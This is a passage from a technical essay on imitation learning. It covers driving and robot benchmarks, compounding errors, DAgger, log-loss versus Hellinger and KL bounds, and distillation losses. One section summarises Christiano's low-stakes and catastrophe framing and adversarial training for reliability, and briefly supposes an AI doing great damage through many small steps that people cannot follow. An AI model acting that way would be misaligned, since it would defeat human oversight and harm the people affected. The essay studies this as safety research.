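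Adding the reward more than halved the remaining failures on the hardest tests, but the car covered about a tenth less distance. The reward also had no term for lanes. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined method by type and found 7 in which the car had encroached on another lane, compared with none among 40 failures of another imitation method. In 15 of the combined method's failures, another vehicle hit the car after it had strayed from the recorded path, compared with 6 for the other method. Some of these collisions may be artifacts of the simulation, in which other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react.

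Waymo later searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual situations, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). Automatic rules picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03%. A model with an excess loss of one nat throughout those miles and none elsewhere would have an average excess loss of 0.0003 nats.

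Researchers commonly score such models by the average distance between the predicted path and the one the vehicle took. Like log-loss, this measure ignores the consequences of departing from the record. Xu and colleagues therefore asked trained raters to score three possible paths in each situation, and gave models credit for staying near the highly rated ones. Among 19 systems that other teams submitted, the two measures were only mildly correlated. WayNet was among the best by distance but had a much lower rater-based score than most. HMVLM did worse than many by distance but ranked near the top on the rater-based score.

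The raters' scale is also a crude measure of how serious a mistake is. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a safety violation and 1 for unnecessary braking. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together, but otherwise a collision counts as only twice as bad as unnecessary braking.

Another approach is to supply demonstrations of the rare cases. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) rebuilt 53 recorded scenes in an editable three-dimensional form and moved a vehicle in each onto a collision course with the car. A path-planning program then worked out how the car could swerve or brake to avoid a collision. They fine-tuned two existing driving models on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes, and tested each version in 2,000 simulated runs on a separate benchmark of near-collisions.

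| | SparseDrive, before | SparseDrive, after | UniAD, before | UniAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in simulation | 52.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| Distance from the reference path after 3 seconds, 20 new critical scenarios | 1.97 m | 2.39 m | 16.77 m | 1.99 m |
| Same distance, ordinary driving | 0.95 m | 1.62 m | 1.77 m | 1.73 m |

SparseDrive crashed about half as often even though it moved further from the reference paths, while UniAD moved much closer to them on the new scenarios and crashed almost as often as before. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed list of candidate paths, to which the researchers had added evasive ones. Adding those paths without the new training raised collisions to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the demonstrations. But Theocharous and colleagues picked the version of SparseDrive that did best in closed-loop simulation after seeing later versions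 get worse, which probably makes the 28.2% somewhat optimistic. The new demonstrator was also a program, and they note that it doesn't model human driving style.

### Making wrong tokens less harmful

A trainer can make errors less harmful instead of making the harmful ones rarer. Suppose a robot arm should stop at 10 mm, and the model gives the right token 90% probability and a wrong one 10%. The loss is 0.105 nats whichever wrong token gets the 10%. But the average error is 0.1 mm if that token means 11 mm, and 10 mm if it means 110 mm.

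The meaning of each token depends on the *action tokenizer*, a program that converts short sequences of robot movements into tokens and back. Developers usually train it first, to reproduce recorded movements accurately, and then train the policy with log-loss to predict the tokens. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, distinguish three outcomes when the policy predicts tokens:

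- In a match, the tokens are the recorded ones, and the error is only what the tokenizer loses in conversion.
- In a benign mismatch, the tokens differ from the recorded ones but stand for a similar movement that would also suit the situation.
- In an uncontrolled mismatch, the tokens stand for some other movement, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

Log-loss training mainly affects how often mismatches happen. It doesn't limit how bad they are, and neither does training the tokenizer to reproduce its input accurately. This matters in practice because the policies often generated token sequences that never appear in the demonstrations.

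To limit the damage, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with similar ones while training the tokenizer, and trained it to recover the original movement. A wrong token from the policy is then more likely to produce a movement close to the right one. They also trained the tokenizer to make its tokens easier to predict. Neither change required access to the policy.

They tested 22 tokenizer designs on three simulated benchmarks. Once reproduction error fell below a certain level, reducing it further no longer predicted success. The two changes together raised success by an average of 10.4 or 11.3 percentage points, depending on how many steps the robot executed before choosing again. Those averages exclude two designs that had never succeeded without the changes. Some designs got worse, including one that fell from 48% to 23% on one benchmark. When a real robot arm stacked blocks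 and hung cups, successes across five designs rose from 56 to 166 out of 300 attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested the changes separately on the simpler of the simulated benchmarks. Training on replaced tokens alone raised success from 65.4% to 72.0%, and using both changes raised it to 74.5%. When they sampled many predictions from each policy, training on replaced tokens reduced the largest errors in movement, although the tokenizer reproduced recorded movements slightly less accurately. This comparison directly tested whether errors had become less severe, but the robots' errors were failed tasks, not disasters.

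### Average performance and catastrophes

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. The period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model, so that if the model starts to behave badly, retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

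To make this precise, he lets $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can change the value of the outcome, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before new data can affect the model, and $T$ the total number of decisions. He wants the total shortfall, compared with a model that does what people want, to be at most of order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall per decision is then at most of order $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$. With $k = 100$ and 100 million decisions, this is about 0.01 if $\rho = 1$ and 100 if $\rho = 10{,}000$. As with the bound of Foster and colleagues, a limit on the average is useful only when the worst case is mild.

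Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still do great damage there if people couldn't understand the steps.

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) covers the other half of the problem. It defines a *catastrophe* as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Christiano measures a learner by two separate numbers, the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and its total reward if it doesn't. Keeping them separate means a high reward can't make up for a catastrophe the way it can in an average.

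Without strong statistical assumptions, demonstrations alone aren't enough to keep the first number low. Christiano therefore adds an oracle, such as a human reviewer, who can look at any record of observations and actions during training and judge whether it is catastrophic. The record can be invented, so training can cover situations that have never happened. Before each real episode, the algorithm searches all possible environments for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. This process ends if the learner is competent, but searching every environment takes exponential time. Christiano's practical substitute is *adversarial training*, in which a second model tries to construct situations that make the first one fail.

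In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues also distinguish average from worst-case performance. They tested adversarial training on a language model that continues stories, using continuations in which someone gets injured as stand-ins for catastrophes. A classifier filtered the model's suggestions, and people used a special tool to search for injuries it had missed. The examples they found were then used for training. Like Christiano's oracle, this requires a separate judgment about which outputs are unacceptable. For an imitator, the closest equivalent is to invent a dangerous situation and record what a good demonstrator would do in it, as *CriticalScenes* did with a path planner in place of a driver.

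Christiano assumes that some policies never cause a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A commenter on his post called this a somewhat strong assumption, because if the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environments will produce a catastrophe however the agent acts. The commenter concluded that either the environment must have limits or the oracle must also judge the agent's decisions. Imitation has another problem, which is that a perfect copy of a driver keeps the driver's mistakes. If the driver causes a disaster through a bad decision once in a million trips, a fleet of copies will cause about ten disasters, on average, in ten million trips, even though its excess loss is zero.

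## Do small errors grow over long sequences?

During training, a model sees only contexts that the demonstrator produced. When the model acts on its own, each of its actions becomes part of the next context, so one unusual action can lead to a situation that the training data doesn't contain. If a model driving a car drifts half a metre to the right, it gets a view of the road that no recorded driver had, and its next steering decision may be worse. If a model writes an odd sentence in a letter, it has to continue from that sentence. This problem is often called *error amplification* or *exposure bias*, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that some researchers have suspected it is a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

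### Growth with the square of the horizon

Suppose a model departs from the demonstrator's action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps when the earlier steps are the demonstrator's own, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $H$ steps, the probability that the model departs at all is at most $H\varepsilon$. After that it may be in unfamiliar contexts and do the wrong thing at every remaining step, which costs at most $H$. The extra cost is therefore at most

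$$H \times H\varepsilon = H^2\varepsilon.$$

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that it is tight, since on some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of the horizon. They cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which the expected number of mistakes is

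$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

This formula fits a series of yes-or-no answers where each answer should repeat the one before. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip puts them right. With an error rate of 0.1%, the expected mistakes are:

| Number of answers | If each earlier answer is correct | If the model builds on its own answers |
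|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 |

Tripling the sequence length from 100 to 300 multiplies the number of mistakes by eight. The growth slows at longer lengths because the model is wrong at most half the time.

### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

Many mistakes are easier to repair than that. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. If a car drifts within its lane, $u$ is small because a competent driver steers back in a second or two, but if it goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as the remaining horizon.

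Ross and colleagues show that if the model departs from the demonstrator in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps *in the contexts that the model itself reaches*, its extra cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one departure can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes every later step. The proof replaces the model with the demonstrator at the last step, then at the last two, and so on until the demonstrator takes all $H$ steps. Each replacement changes the cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the two disagree at that step, and these probabilities add up to $H\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, $H$ = 300 and $u$ = 3, the bound is 0.9, compared with 90 from the earlier bound.

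The catch is that ordinary recordings don't contain the demonstrator's answers in the model's own contexts. *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", collects them:

1. Train a model on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the model act, and record the contexts it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those contexts.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new model on all of it, and go back to step 2.

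The trainer keeps whichever version does best on validation data. Ross and colleagues prove that at least one version has an extra cost of at most $uH\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$ and with enough data in each round. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best model in the class on all the contexts collected, so corrections don't help with behavior that the class cannot represent. In their tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* However, DAgger takes up the demonstrator's time. For a language model, someone would have to continue letters that the model had half written.

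Corrections also help when another player can push the model into positions missing from its training data. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, study games where the records contain only positions that experts reach against each other. An opponent who makes an odd opening move can lead the copy into positions outside those records, so a copy that does as well as the experts against expert play may still be easy to exploit. For any method that learns only from recordings, the amount of data needed depends on how well the recordings cover the positions such an opponent can reach. Asking the expert about positions that arise in play removes this dependence, and a method that does so clearly beat behavior cloning at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

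### What 0.001 nats per token allows

The $H^2$ argument assumes a fixed error per step. The guarantee for log-loss in a well-specified class instead limits the error over the whole sequence, so that error need not grow with the horizon. The two are consistent because, if the error over the whole sequence is fixed, the error per step shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

Suppose a model has an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token. By the chain rule, the excess loss of a 1,000-token text is

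$$1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1 \text{ nat}.$$

The limit on undemonstrated behavior is then $1 - e^{-1}$, so up to 63% of the texts could contain something no demonstrator would write. For 100-token texts, the limit is 9.5%. Keeping it at 1% for 1,000-token texts would require an excess loss of about 0.00001 nats per token.

A model reaches the 63% if its only error is to put 0.1% of its probability at every token on something no demonstrator would write there. Another model can have the same excess loss, 0.001 nats per token, and still write only texts that the demonstrator might have written. This happens if, at each step, the demonstrator chooses each of two words half the time and the model chooses them 52.2% and 47.8% of the time.

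The two OLMo 2 models sometimes produced invalid tokens, and even a tiny chance of doing so at each step adds up over a long text. If their rates stayed the same over 10,000 bytes, the chance of at least one invalid token would be 94% for the smaller model and 88% for the larger. These errors are harmless, but the damage from other errors depends on what the model writes next, in a context that the training records can't include.

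### When training picks the worse model

If the class doesn't contain the demonstrator, log-loss can do worse on long sequences even with unlimited data. Suppose the clerk answers every file with one of a few fixed letters of 300 tokens. Renewals make up 5% of the files, and one file in 10,000 is in Welsh. The class contains only two models:

- Model A is perfect except on Welsh files, where it gives each correct token a probability of 10%. It practically never gets a Welsh letter right.
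- Model B is perfect except on renewals, where it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss on one Welsh letter (nats) | 691 | 0 |
| Excess loss on one renewal letter (nats) | 0 | 0.223 |
| Average excess loss (nats) | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| Letters with a mistake | 0.01% | 1% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the clerk | 0.0002 | 0.0106 |

Log-loss training picks Model B, which makes 100 times as many mistakes as Model A, because the letters are long. Model A's loss is 2.3 nats on every token of a Welsh letter, although a letter counts as at most one mistake. If the letters had 40 tokens instead of 300, training would pick Model A.

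Whether Model B is worse depends on what the office wants. Model A fails every Welsh applicant, and an office with a duty to serve them might prefer a few faulty renewals. But the log-loss ranking would be the same whether or not the Welsh letters mattered to the office.

Rohatgi and colleagues use a construction like this one to prove the general result. Even if the best model in the class is within a Hellinger distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator, log-loss may pick a model whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, until that distance reaches its maximum. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $H$ = 1,000, the squared distance rises from 0.0001 to order 0.1, and the possible shortfall on a 0-to-1 score rises from about 1% to about 30%. The increase is also proportional to $\ln W$, where $W$ is the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability for a token and the model's.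 In the example, $W$ is 10. If Model A gave the Welsh tokens zero probability, a single Welsh record would rule it out however good it was elsewhere, and there would be no limit on how much worse the chosen model could be.

They also propose two fixes. If the demonstrator is another model, the trainer knows its probabilities and can mix a tiny share of them into the candidate's before taking the logarithm, which keeps the loss finite. To guard against an unlucky sample, the trainer can fit several models on separate parts of the data and compare them on the rest. Even with both fixes, the factor of about $H$ remains.

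### A barrier for token-by-token losses

Replacing log-loss with another loss summed over tokens can't remove the factor in general. To prove this, Rohatgi and colleagues describe a demonstrator who always writes the same secret code of $H$ binary digits. The context is a random string of the same length, which the demonstrator ignores.

The model has a separate component for each position, and each component stores a guess at the entire code. The component for position $h$ writes the $h$th digit of its guess. If the text so far contradicts the guess, or the context equals the guess, the component writes an error mark instead. If every component stores the right code, the model fails in only one context out of $2^H$.

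A loss at position $h$ depends only on the first $h$ digits of the code, so it is the same for every code that starts with those digits. A trainer who sets the components in order can keep the same guess until a new digit contradicts it, which happens at about half the positions. This produces about $H/2$ different guesses, and each one adds a context in which the whole model fails. For a 10-digit code, the model fails in 5.5 of the 1,024 contexts on average, instead of one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that works through the positions in this way can guarantee a squared Hellinger distance below $H/8$ times the best possible.

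The proof also covers some methods that query the demonstrator, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to practice. First, its model has separate parameters for each position, whereas language models usually share parameters across positions. Second, at 300 digits, both the best model and the trained one fail in far fewer than one context in $10^{80}$, so the factor of $H$ multiplies an error too small to notice. Rohatgi and colleagues list a stronger construction as an open problem.

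In principle, a method that looks at whole sequences avoids the factor. The *ρ-estimator*, which the statisticians Baraud and Birgé developed, compares two models on each record by taking the ratio $r$ of the probabilities they give to the entire sequence. It then converts the ratio to a number between −1 and 1:

$$\tau(r) = \frac{\sqrt{1/r} - 1}{\sqrt{1/r} + 1}.$$

The ρ-estimator adds these numbers up over the records and picks the model whose worst total against any rival is lowest. In the clerk's example, 10,000 files include on average one Welsh letter and 500 renewals. The Welsh letter counts 1 point against Model A, and the renewals count 0.056 each against Model B, or 28 in total, so the ρ-estimator picks Model A. Log-loss gives totals of 691 nats against Model A and 112 against Model B, so it picks Model B.

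Choosing between two models this way is easy, but training a large network would mean searching for the best model and its strongest rival at the same time, using a loss that doesn't split into separate terms for each token. Rohatgi and colleagues call this impractical. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant or limit it to very slow growth with $H$, even for simple models that apply a softmax to fixed features. This doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they found an efficient algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens together and reduces the factor to about $H/K$, for any fixed $K$.

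### The same question measured in nats

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure the error by forward KL instead of Hellinger distance and find no such factor. They assume that $\ln(p/q)$ is at most $G$ for every token, so the model's probability never falls too far below the demonstrator's. For a class with shared parameters, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

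$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{q}) \lesssim (1+\eta)\min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \frac{(1+\eta)^2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{(HG+1)\ln(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\eta$ can be any positive number. The first term is the *approximation error*, which comes from the limits of the class, and the second is the *estimation error*, which comes from having only $n$ sequences.

The factor on the approximation error doesn't depend on $H$. We should expect this, because log-loss minimizes forward KL, which adds up exactly over the steps of a sequence. Squared Hellinger distance doesn't add up this way. For one Welsh letter, Model A's squared distances on the separate tokens add up to about 410, but the squared distance for the whole letter can't exceed 2.

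The estimation error grows in proportion to $H$, and Xu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general. To see how the error can grow, suppose a demonstrator writes one letter in 10,000 in Welsh, on average, and a trainer has 10,000 of the letters. There is a 37% chance that none of them is in Welsh. A model trained on them could then lose up to $G$ nats on every token of every Welsh letter, which would add up to $HG/10{,}000$ to its expected loss.

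| How the error grows with $H$ | Squared Hellinger distance | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error, relative to the best model | In proportion to $H$ | No growth |
| Estimation error, shared parameters | No growth | In proportion to $H$ |
| Estimation error, separate parameters for each step | In proportion to $H$ | In proportion to $H$, up to a logarithm |

The two papers are consistent because they measure error differently. The example with Models A and B meets the assumptions of both, with $G = \ln 10$, and training picks Model B. Model B is the best in the class by KL, but by squared Hellinger distance Model A is the best and Model B is 53 times as far from the clerk. Rohatgi and colleagues' guarantee for ordinary log-loss also needs bounded ratios, so that assumption doesn't explain the difference. Without such a bound, every model in the class could have infinite KL, and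 the KL guarantee would place no limit on the error.

Xu and colleagues call the factor of $H$ a "metric-induced artifact" and argue that it is better for the horizon to affect the estimation error, which shrinks with more data. They are right that log-loss finds the best model as measured by KL. But that model's KL usually grows with the horizon, so the error can become large even without an extra factor of $H$.

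Their guarantee also gives only a loose bound on outcomes. They use Pinsker's inequality to show that the gap on any 0-to-1 score is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 7.5% for Model B and 18.6% for Model A. The real gaps are at most 1% for Model B and 0.01% for Model A, so the KL bound is correct but ranks the models in the wrong order when the score counts correct letters.

### Actions on a continuous scale

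Errors can grow much faster when a model outputs a continuous value, such as a steering angle, than when it picks tokens, because a steering angle is nearly always slightly off, while a token can match the demonstrator's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in control problems that look easy, with a simple demonstrator and a simple learned policy. With discrete tokens, the error grows at most polynomially with the horizon.

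The guarantee for whole sequences doesn't help here. If the driver always steers at exactly 10 degrees and the model always steers at 10.01, they never take the same action, so their Hellinger distance is at its maximum.

A small example shows how errors can grow exponentially. Suppose a car's distance from the center of its lane is $y$, and each steering action $a$ changes it to $y + a$. The recorded driver is always in the center and never steers, so every record has $y = 0$ and $a = 0$. Any rule of the form $a = ky$ fits these records perfectly. With $k = -0.5$, the car halves its distance from the center at every step. With $k = 0.1$, the distance grows by 10% at every step, so if a gust of wind moves the car one millimetre off center, it is 13.8 metres away after 100 steps.

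More recordings of perfect driving wouldn't distinguish the two rules, but a few recordings of the driver returning to the center from the edge of the lane would. This fits another of the paper's results, that ordinary behavior cloning avoids compounding errors if the demonstrator's data are spread out enough.

The paper gives evidence that more sophisticated policies can reduce the exponential growth in error. But it also proves that, for a general class of smooth policies that sample actions from a distribution based on the current state, either the growth is still exponential or the error when the policy is run shrinks more slowly with data than the error on the demonstrator's states. If the system may be unstable, so that small deviations grow unless corrected, no method can avoid exponential growth without letting the model interact with the system during training.

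## Would another loss keep the optimum and avoid these failures?

Many measures of the difference between two distributions are zero only when the distributions are equal. A model that can represent the demonstrator therefore has the same best answer under all of them. One large family is the *f-divergences*:

$$D_f(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a q(a)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(u) = u \ln u$ gives forward KL, $-\ln u$ gives reverse KL, and $\tfrac12|u - 1|$ gives total variation distance.

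Changing the loss can't fix failures caused by the target or the records. If a clerk refuses 1% of applicants because of a fraud register that the model never receives, the best copy refuses 1% at random under any of these losses. None of these losses accounts for how serious a mistake is unless a trainer adds weights.

The choice of divergence also matters little once the model is close to the demonstrator. For any smooth $f$, the divergence is then roughly a constant times $\sum_a (p(a)-q(a))^2/p(a)$. For forward and reverse KL the constant is ½, which gives 0.024 nats for the model that assigns 60%, 39% and 1%. The exact values are 0.022 for forward KL and 0.023 for reverse. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* proves that forward and reverse KL push the parameters in the same direction when the model is this close, and tests this with a small student network. The student's entropy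 was almost the same under both losses when it had few contexts to learn, but differed when there were too many for it to fit.

Even with a limited model, changing the loss doesn't always change the optimum. The model that must ask and refuse equally often ends up with the same probabilities under log-loss, the Brier score, the spherical score and total variation, and only reverse KL gives different ones.

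### Other strictly proper scores

Like log-loss, the Brier and spherical scores need only the demonstrator's records, but their gradients are much smaller when the model gives a recorded token very little probability. For an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, the derivative of the loss with respect to the recorded token's logit has a size of almost 1 under log-loss, 0.0056 under the spherical score and 0.00006 under the Brier score.

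When Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models from scratch, the models trained with log-loss learned fastest and performed best, while those trained with Brier loss were slowest and worst. The researchers suggest that log-loss did better partly because its gradients are larger early in training and partly because the settings had been tuned for it. Adaptive optimizers cancel much of any uniform difference in gradient scale, so gradient size is probably not the whole explanation.

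Because the push is weak, a model also loses little score by leaving out rare actions. In one calculation, Shao and colleagues set a target of 90.1% for one label and 0.1% for each of 99 others. A model that gave the first label all the probability got a spherical score of 0.9010, and the best possible score was 0.9011. The same model's logarithmic score was minus infinity. To make models match such targets, they added a logarithmic term for any label whose predicted probability was too low.

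The two scores did much better when used in a second stage, after log-loss training. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a 2023 family of language models, on 52,000 instruction-following examples, changing only the loss. The table shows their average results on four translation tasks. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation.

| Fine-tuning loss | LLaMA-7B, average BLEU | LLaMA-13B, average BLEU |
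|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| Brier | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Spherical | 21.0 | 22.1 |

These gains don't show better imitation. Shao and colleagues generated the translations with beam search, which looks for one highly probable output instead of sampling from the model's distribution. Fine-tuning a smaller translation model with the Brier score raised BLEU but made its log-loss on test data clearly worse. On open-ended questions, the LLaMA models tuned with Brier or spherical scores were stronger at extraction and reasoning, while the log-loss version was stronger at writing and role-play.

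### Total variation distance

Total variation distance can be written in two ways:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)| = 1 - \sum_a \min\big(p(a), q(a)\big).$$

Total variation distance is an appealing training target because, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out, it equals the most an imitator's average score can fall below the demonstrator's, for any score between 0 and 1. Hellinger distance only bounds that shortfall.

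Leaving out a rare action adds little to the total variation distance. A model that never refuses, and otherwise copies the clerk, is at a distance of 0.01. A limited model that minimizes this distance can therefore ignore a minority of cases completely. For example, the one-parameter driver must proceed equally often at routine and hazardous junctions. If 40% of junctions are hazardous, minimizing log-loss makes the model proceed 58% of the time, which is the recorded driver's average rate across junctions. Minimizing total variation makes it proceed 90% of the time, which is the median rate, and the hazardous junctions have no influence until they make up half the cases.

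Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, count it as a strength that a total variation loss can discard rare outputs. Training text contains errors, such as summaries that mention facts missing from the article, and log-loss forces a model to give all of them some probability. But a rare deliberate decision looks the same in the records as a rare mistake, and the total variation loss discards both.

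The larger difficulty is that the gradient depends on $p$. For each recorded action, training should raise $q(a)$ if it is below $p(a)$ and otherwise leave it alone, and records of human behavior don't contain $p(a)$. Ji and colleagues begin by replacing $p$ with a distribution that puts all its probability on the recorded token. The average distance from that stand-in is

$$1 - \sum_a p(a)\,q(a),$$

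which is one minus the improper linear score. They prove that it is an upper bound on the true distance, and argue that minimizing it therefore minimizes the distance. For the clerk that is wrong. The bound is lowest, at 0.30, when the model approves everything, and a perfect copy gets 0.426 although its true distance is zero.

Their practical loss, TaiLr, multiplies the log-loss on each token by

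$$\frac{q(a)}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q(a)},$$

treating this weight as a constant when computing gradients. At $\gamma = 0$ it is ordinary log-loss, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the linear score. In between, training maximizes the average of $\ln(\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q(a))$, which is still not proper. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a model of the clerk ends at 75.3% approvals, 24.7% questions and no refusals. (Ji and colleagues keep the weight above a minimum, which would preserve a few refusals.) About 0.1 worked best for translation, and about 0.00001 for writing stories, where many continuations are reasonable.

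In one experiment, the demonstrator was a small network trained on image captions, so its probabilities were known. Two networks of the same design each learned from 10,000 of its captions, one with log-loss and one with TaiLr. The TaiLr network's captions were more predictable under the demonstrator, with a perplexity of 26.9 against 31.6 for the log-loss network's, and the two networks predicted held-out captions about equally well. The extra error from continuing their own text instead of the demonstrator's was 8.6% for the TaiLr network and 40.1% for the log-loss network. So with little data, an improper loss can beat log-loss even when the model could represent the demonstrator.

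The gains on practical tasks were smaller. Translation BLEU rose from 34.27 to 35.05 in Ji and colleagues' own test. When Shao and colleagues reimplemented the method, it raised BLEU from 27.61 to 27.95 on a different translation task but lowered a summarization score from 39.72 to 39.11.

### Reverse KL needs a demonstrator that can report probabilities

Reverse KL splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\sum_a q(a) \ln p(a) - \mathrm{Ent}(q).$$

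Minimizing the reverse KL divergence amounts to reinforcement learning with $\ln p(a)$ as the reward and a bonus for staying random. The average is over the model's own actions, so the trainer needs $\ln p(a)$ for any action the model tries, including letters that aren't in the records. A teacher model can compute that number, but a clerk can't state the probability that they would have written a particular 300-token letter.

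The records can't replace the clerk's own probabilities here. Any letter missing from them has an estimated probability of zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity. Zhang and colleagues, whose network captured seven clusters under reverse KL, call the divergence ill-defined in this situation. They added the same random noise to both the data and the model's outputs, which works for points and images but has no obvious equivalent for text.

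A trainer who wants to use reverse KL for human writing can first train a large model by log-loss and then use that model as the teacher. The student's target then includes the teacher's errors, which leaves the student open to teacher hacking.

Reverse KL penalizes a student very little for dropping a minority behavior. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, show this for a teacher with several separate kinds of output, where kind $k$ has a share $\pi_k$. A student that copies only kind $j$ has a reverse KL of $-\ln \pi_j$, regardless of the number or content of the other kinds, so copying the most common kind gives the lowest loss of these options. If that kind makes up 99% of the teacher's output, dropping everything else adds about 0.01 nats to the loss. They compressed a video generator from 50 computing steps to 4. Ordinary reverse KL training gave failed camera movements,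 very slow action and broken layouts. Adding a second loss, which matched how similar the frames and videos were to one another, raised the overall benchmark score from 83.38 to 84.46. They also blame the original method for correcting each part of a video separately, so the result doesn't measure the harm from reverse KL alone.

### Forward against reverse KL in language models

In distilling language models, reverse KL usually gives slightly better test scores than forward KL. Kim and Baek compared their own method with several established ones, including supervised KD, which trains with forward KL on text the teacher wrote, and MiniLLM, which trains with reverse KL on text the student wrote. The table gives the average accuracy over the same six tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and science.

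| Teacher and student | Student before distillation | Supervised KD | MiniLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion to 1.5 billion parameters | 42.3 | 42.1 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion to 2 billion | 38.9 | 39.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion to 1.7 billion | 48.8 | 49.3 | 50.6 |

MiniLLM leads by about one point each time, but the two methods differ in both the loss and the text they train on, so the table doesn't show that reverse KL caused the lead. The matched mathematics comparisons in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, where reverse KL led by 2.45 points, are better evidence on accuracy.

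*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* separates the effects of the loss and the training text on variety by distilling three Qwen3 teachers into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, using each loss on each kind of text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both kinds of text. Training on the student's own text made the student slightly more random, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the loss. Each setting had only one training run, though the pattern was consistent. The drop in variety that people associate with training on a student's own text therefore seems to come from reverse KL.

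Many developers now mix the two directions:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \beta p + (1-\beta) q.$$

Training behaves like forward KL when $\beta$ is near 0 and like reverse KL when it is near 1. The mixture matters most in *self-distillation*, where the teacher is the student with extra information, such as feedback on its answer. The extra information makes the teacher less random, and each new teacher comes from a student that has already lost some randomness. In the same paper's tests on chemistry questions, pure reverse KL made the entropy collapse, while an even mixture kept it stable. Settings that avoided this collapse differed in accuracy by only a few percentage points. The paper also found that the code behind an earlier self-distillation study used forward KL, though the study reported reverse KL.

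### Smoothing log-loss with the teacher's probabilities

A teacher's probabilities can also repair log-loss itself. In Rohatgi and colleagues' smoothed objective, $\lambda$ is the teacher's share:

$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ln\Big((1-\lambda)\,q(a_h^i \mid x_h^i) + \lambda\, p(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)\Big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{H^2 n}.$$

The mixture of $p$ and $q$ equals $p$ only when $q = p$, so the optimum is unchanged. Training needs $p$ only for the recorded tokens, and the teacher can save those probabilities as it generates the text, while reverse KL requires the teacher to score new text throughout training.

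With 10,000 letters of 300 tokens, $\lambda$ is about one in 900 million. If the model gives a token zero probability, its loss on that token is then at most 20.6 nats above the teacher's, instead of infinite. At that $\lambda$, a model that never refuses has an excess loss of about 0.2 nats. The teacher's share is mixed in only during training, so the finished model still never refuses.

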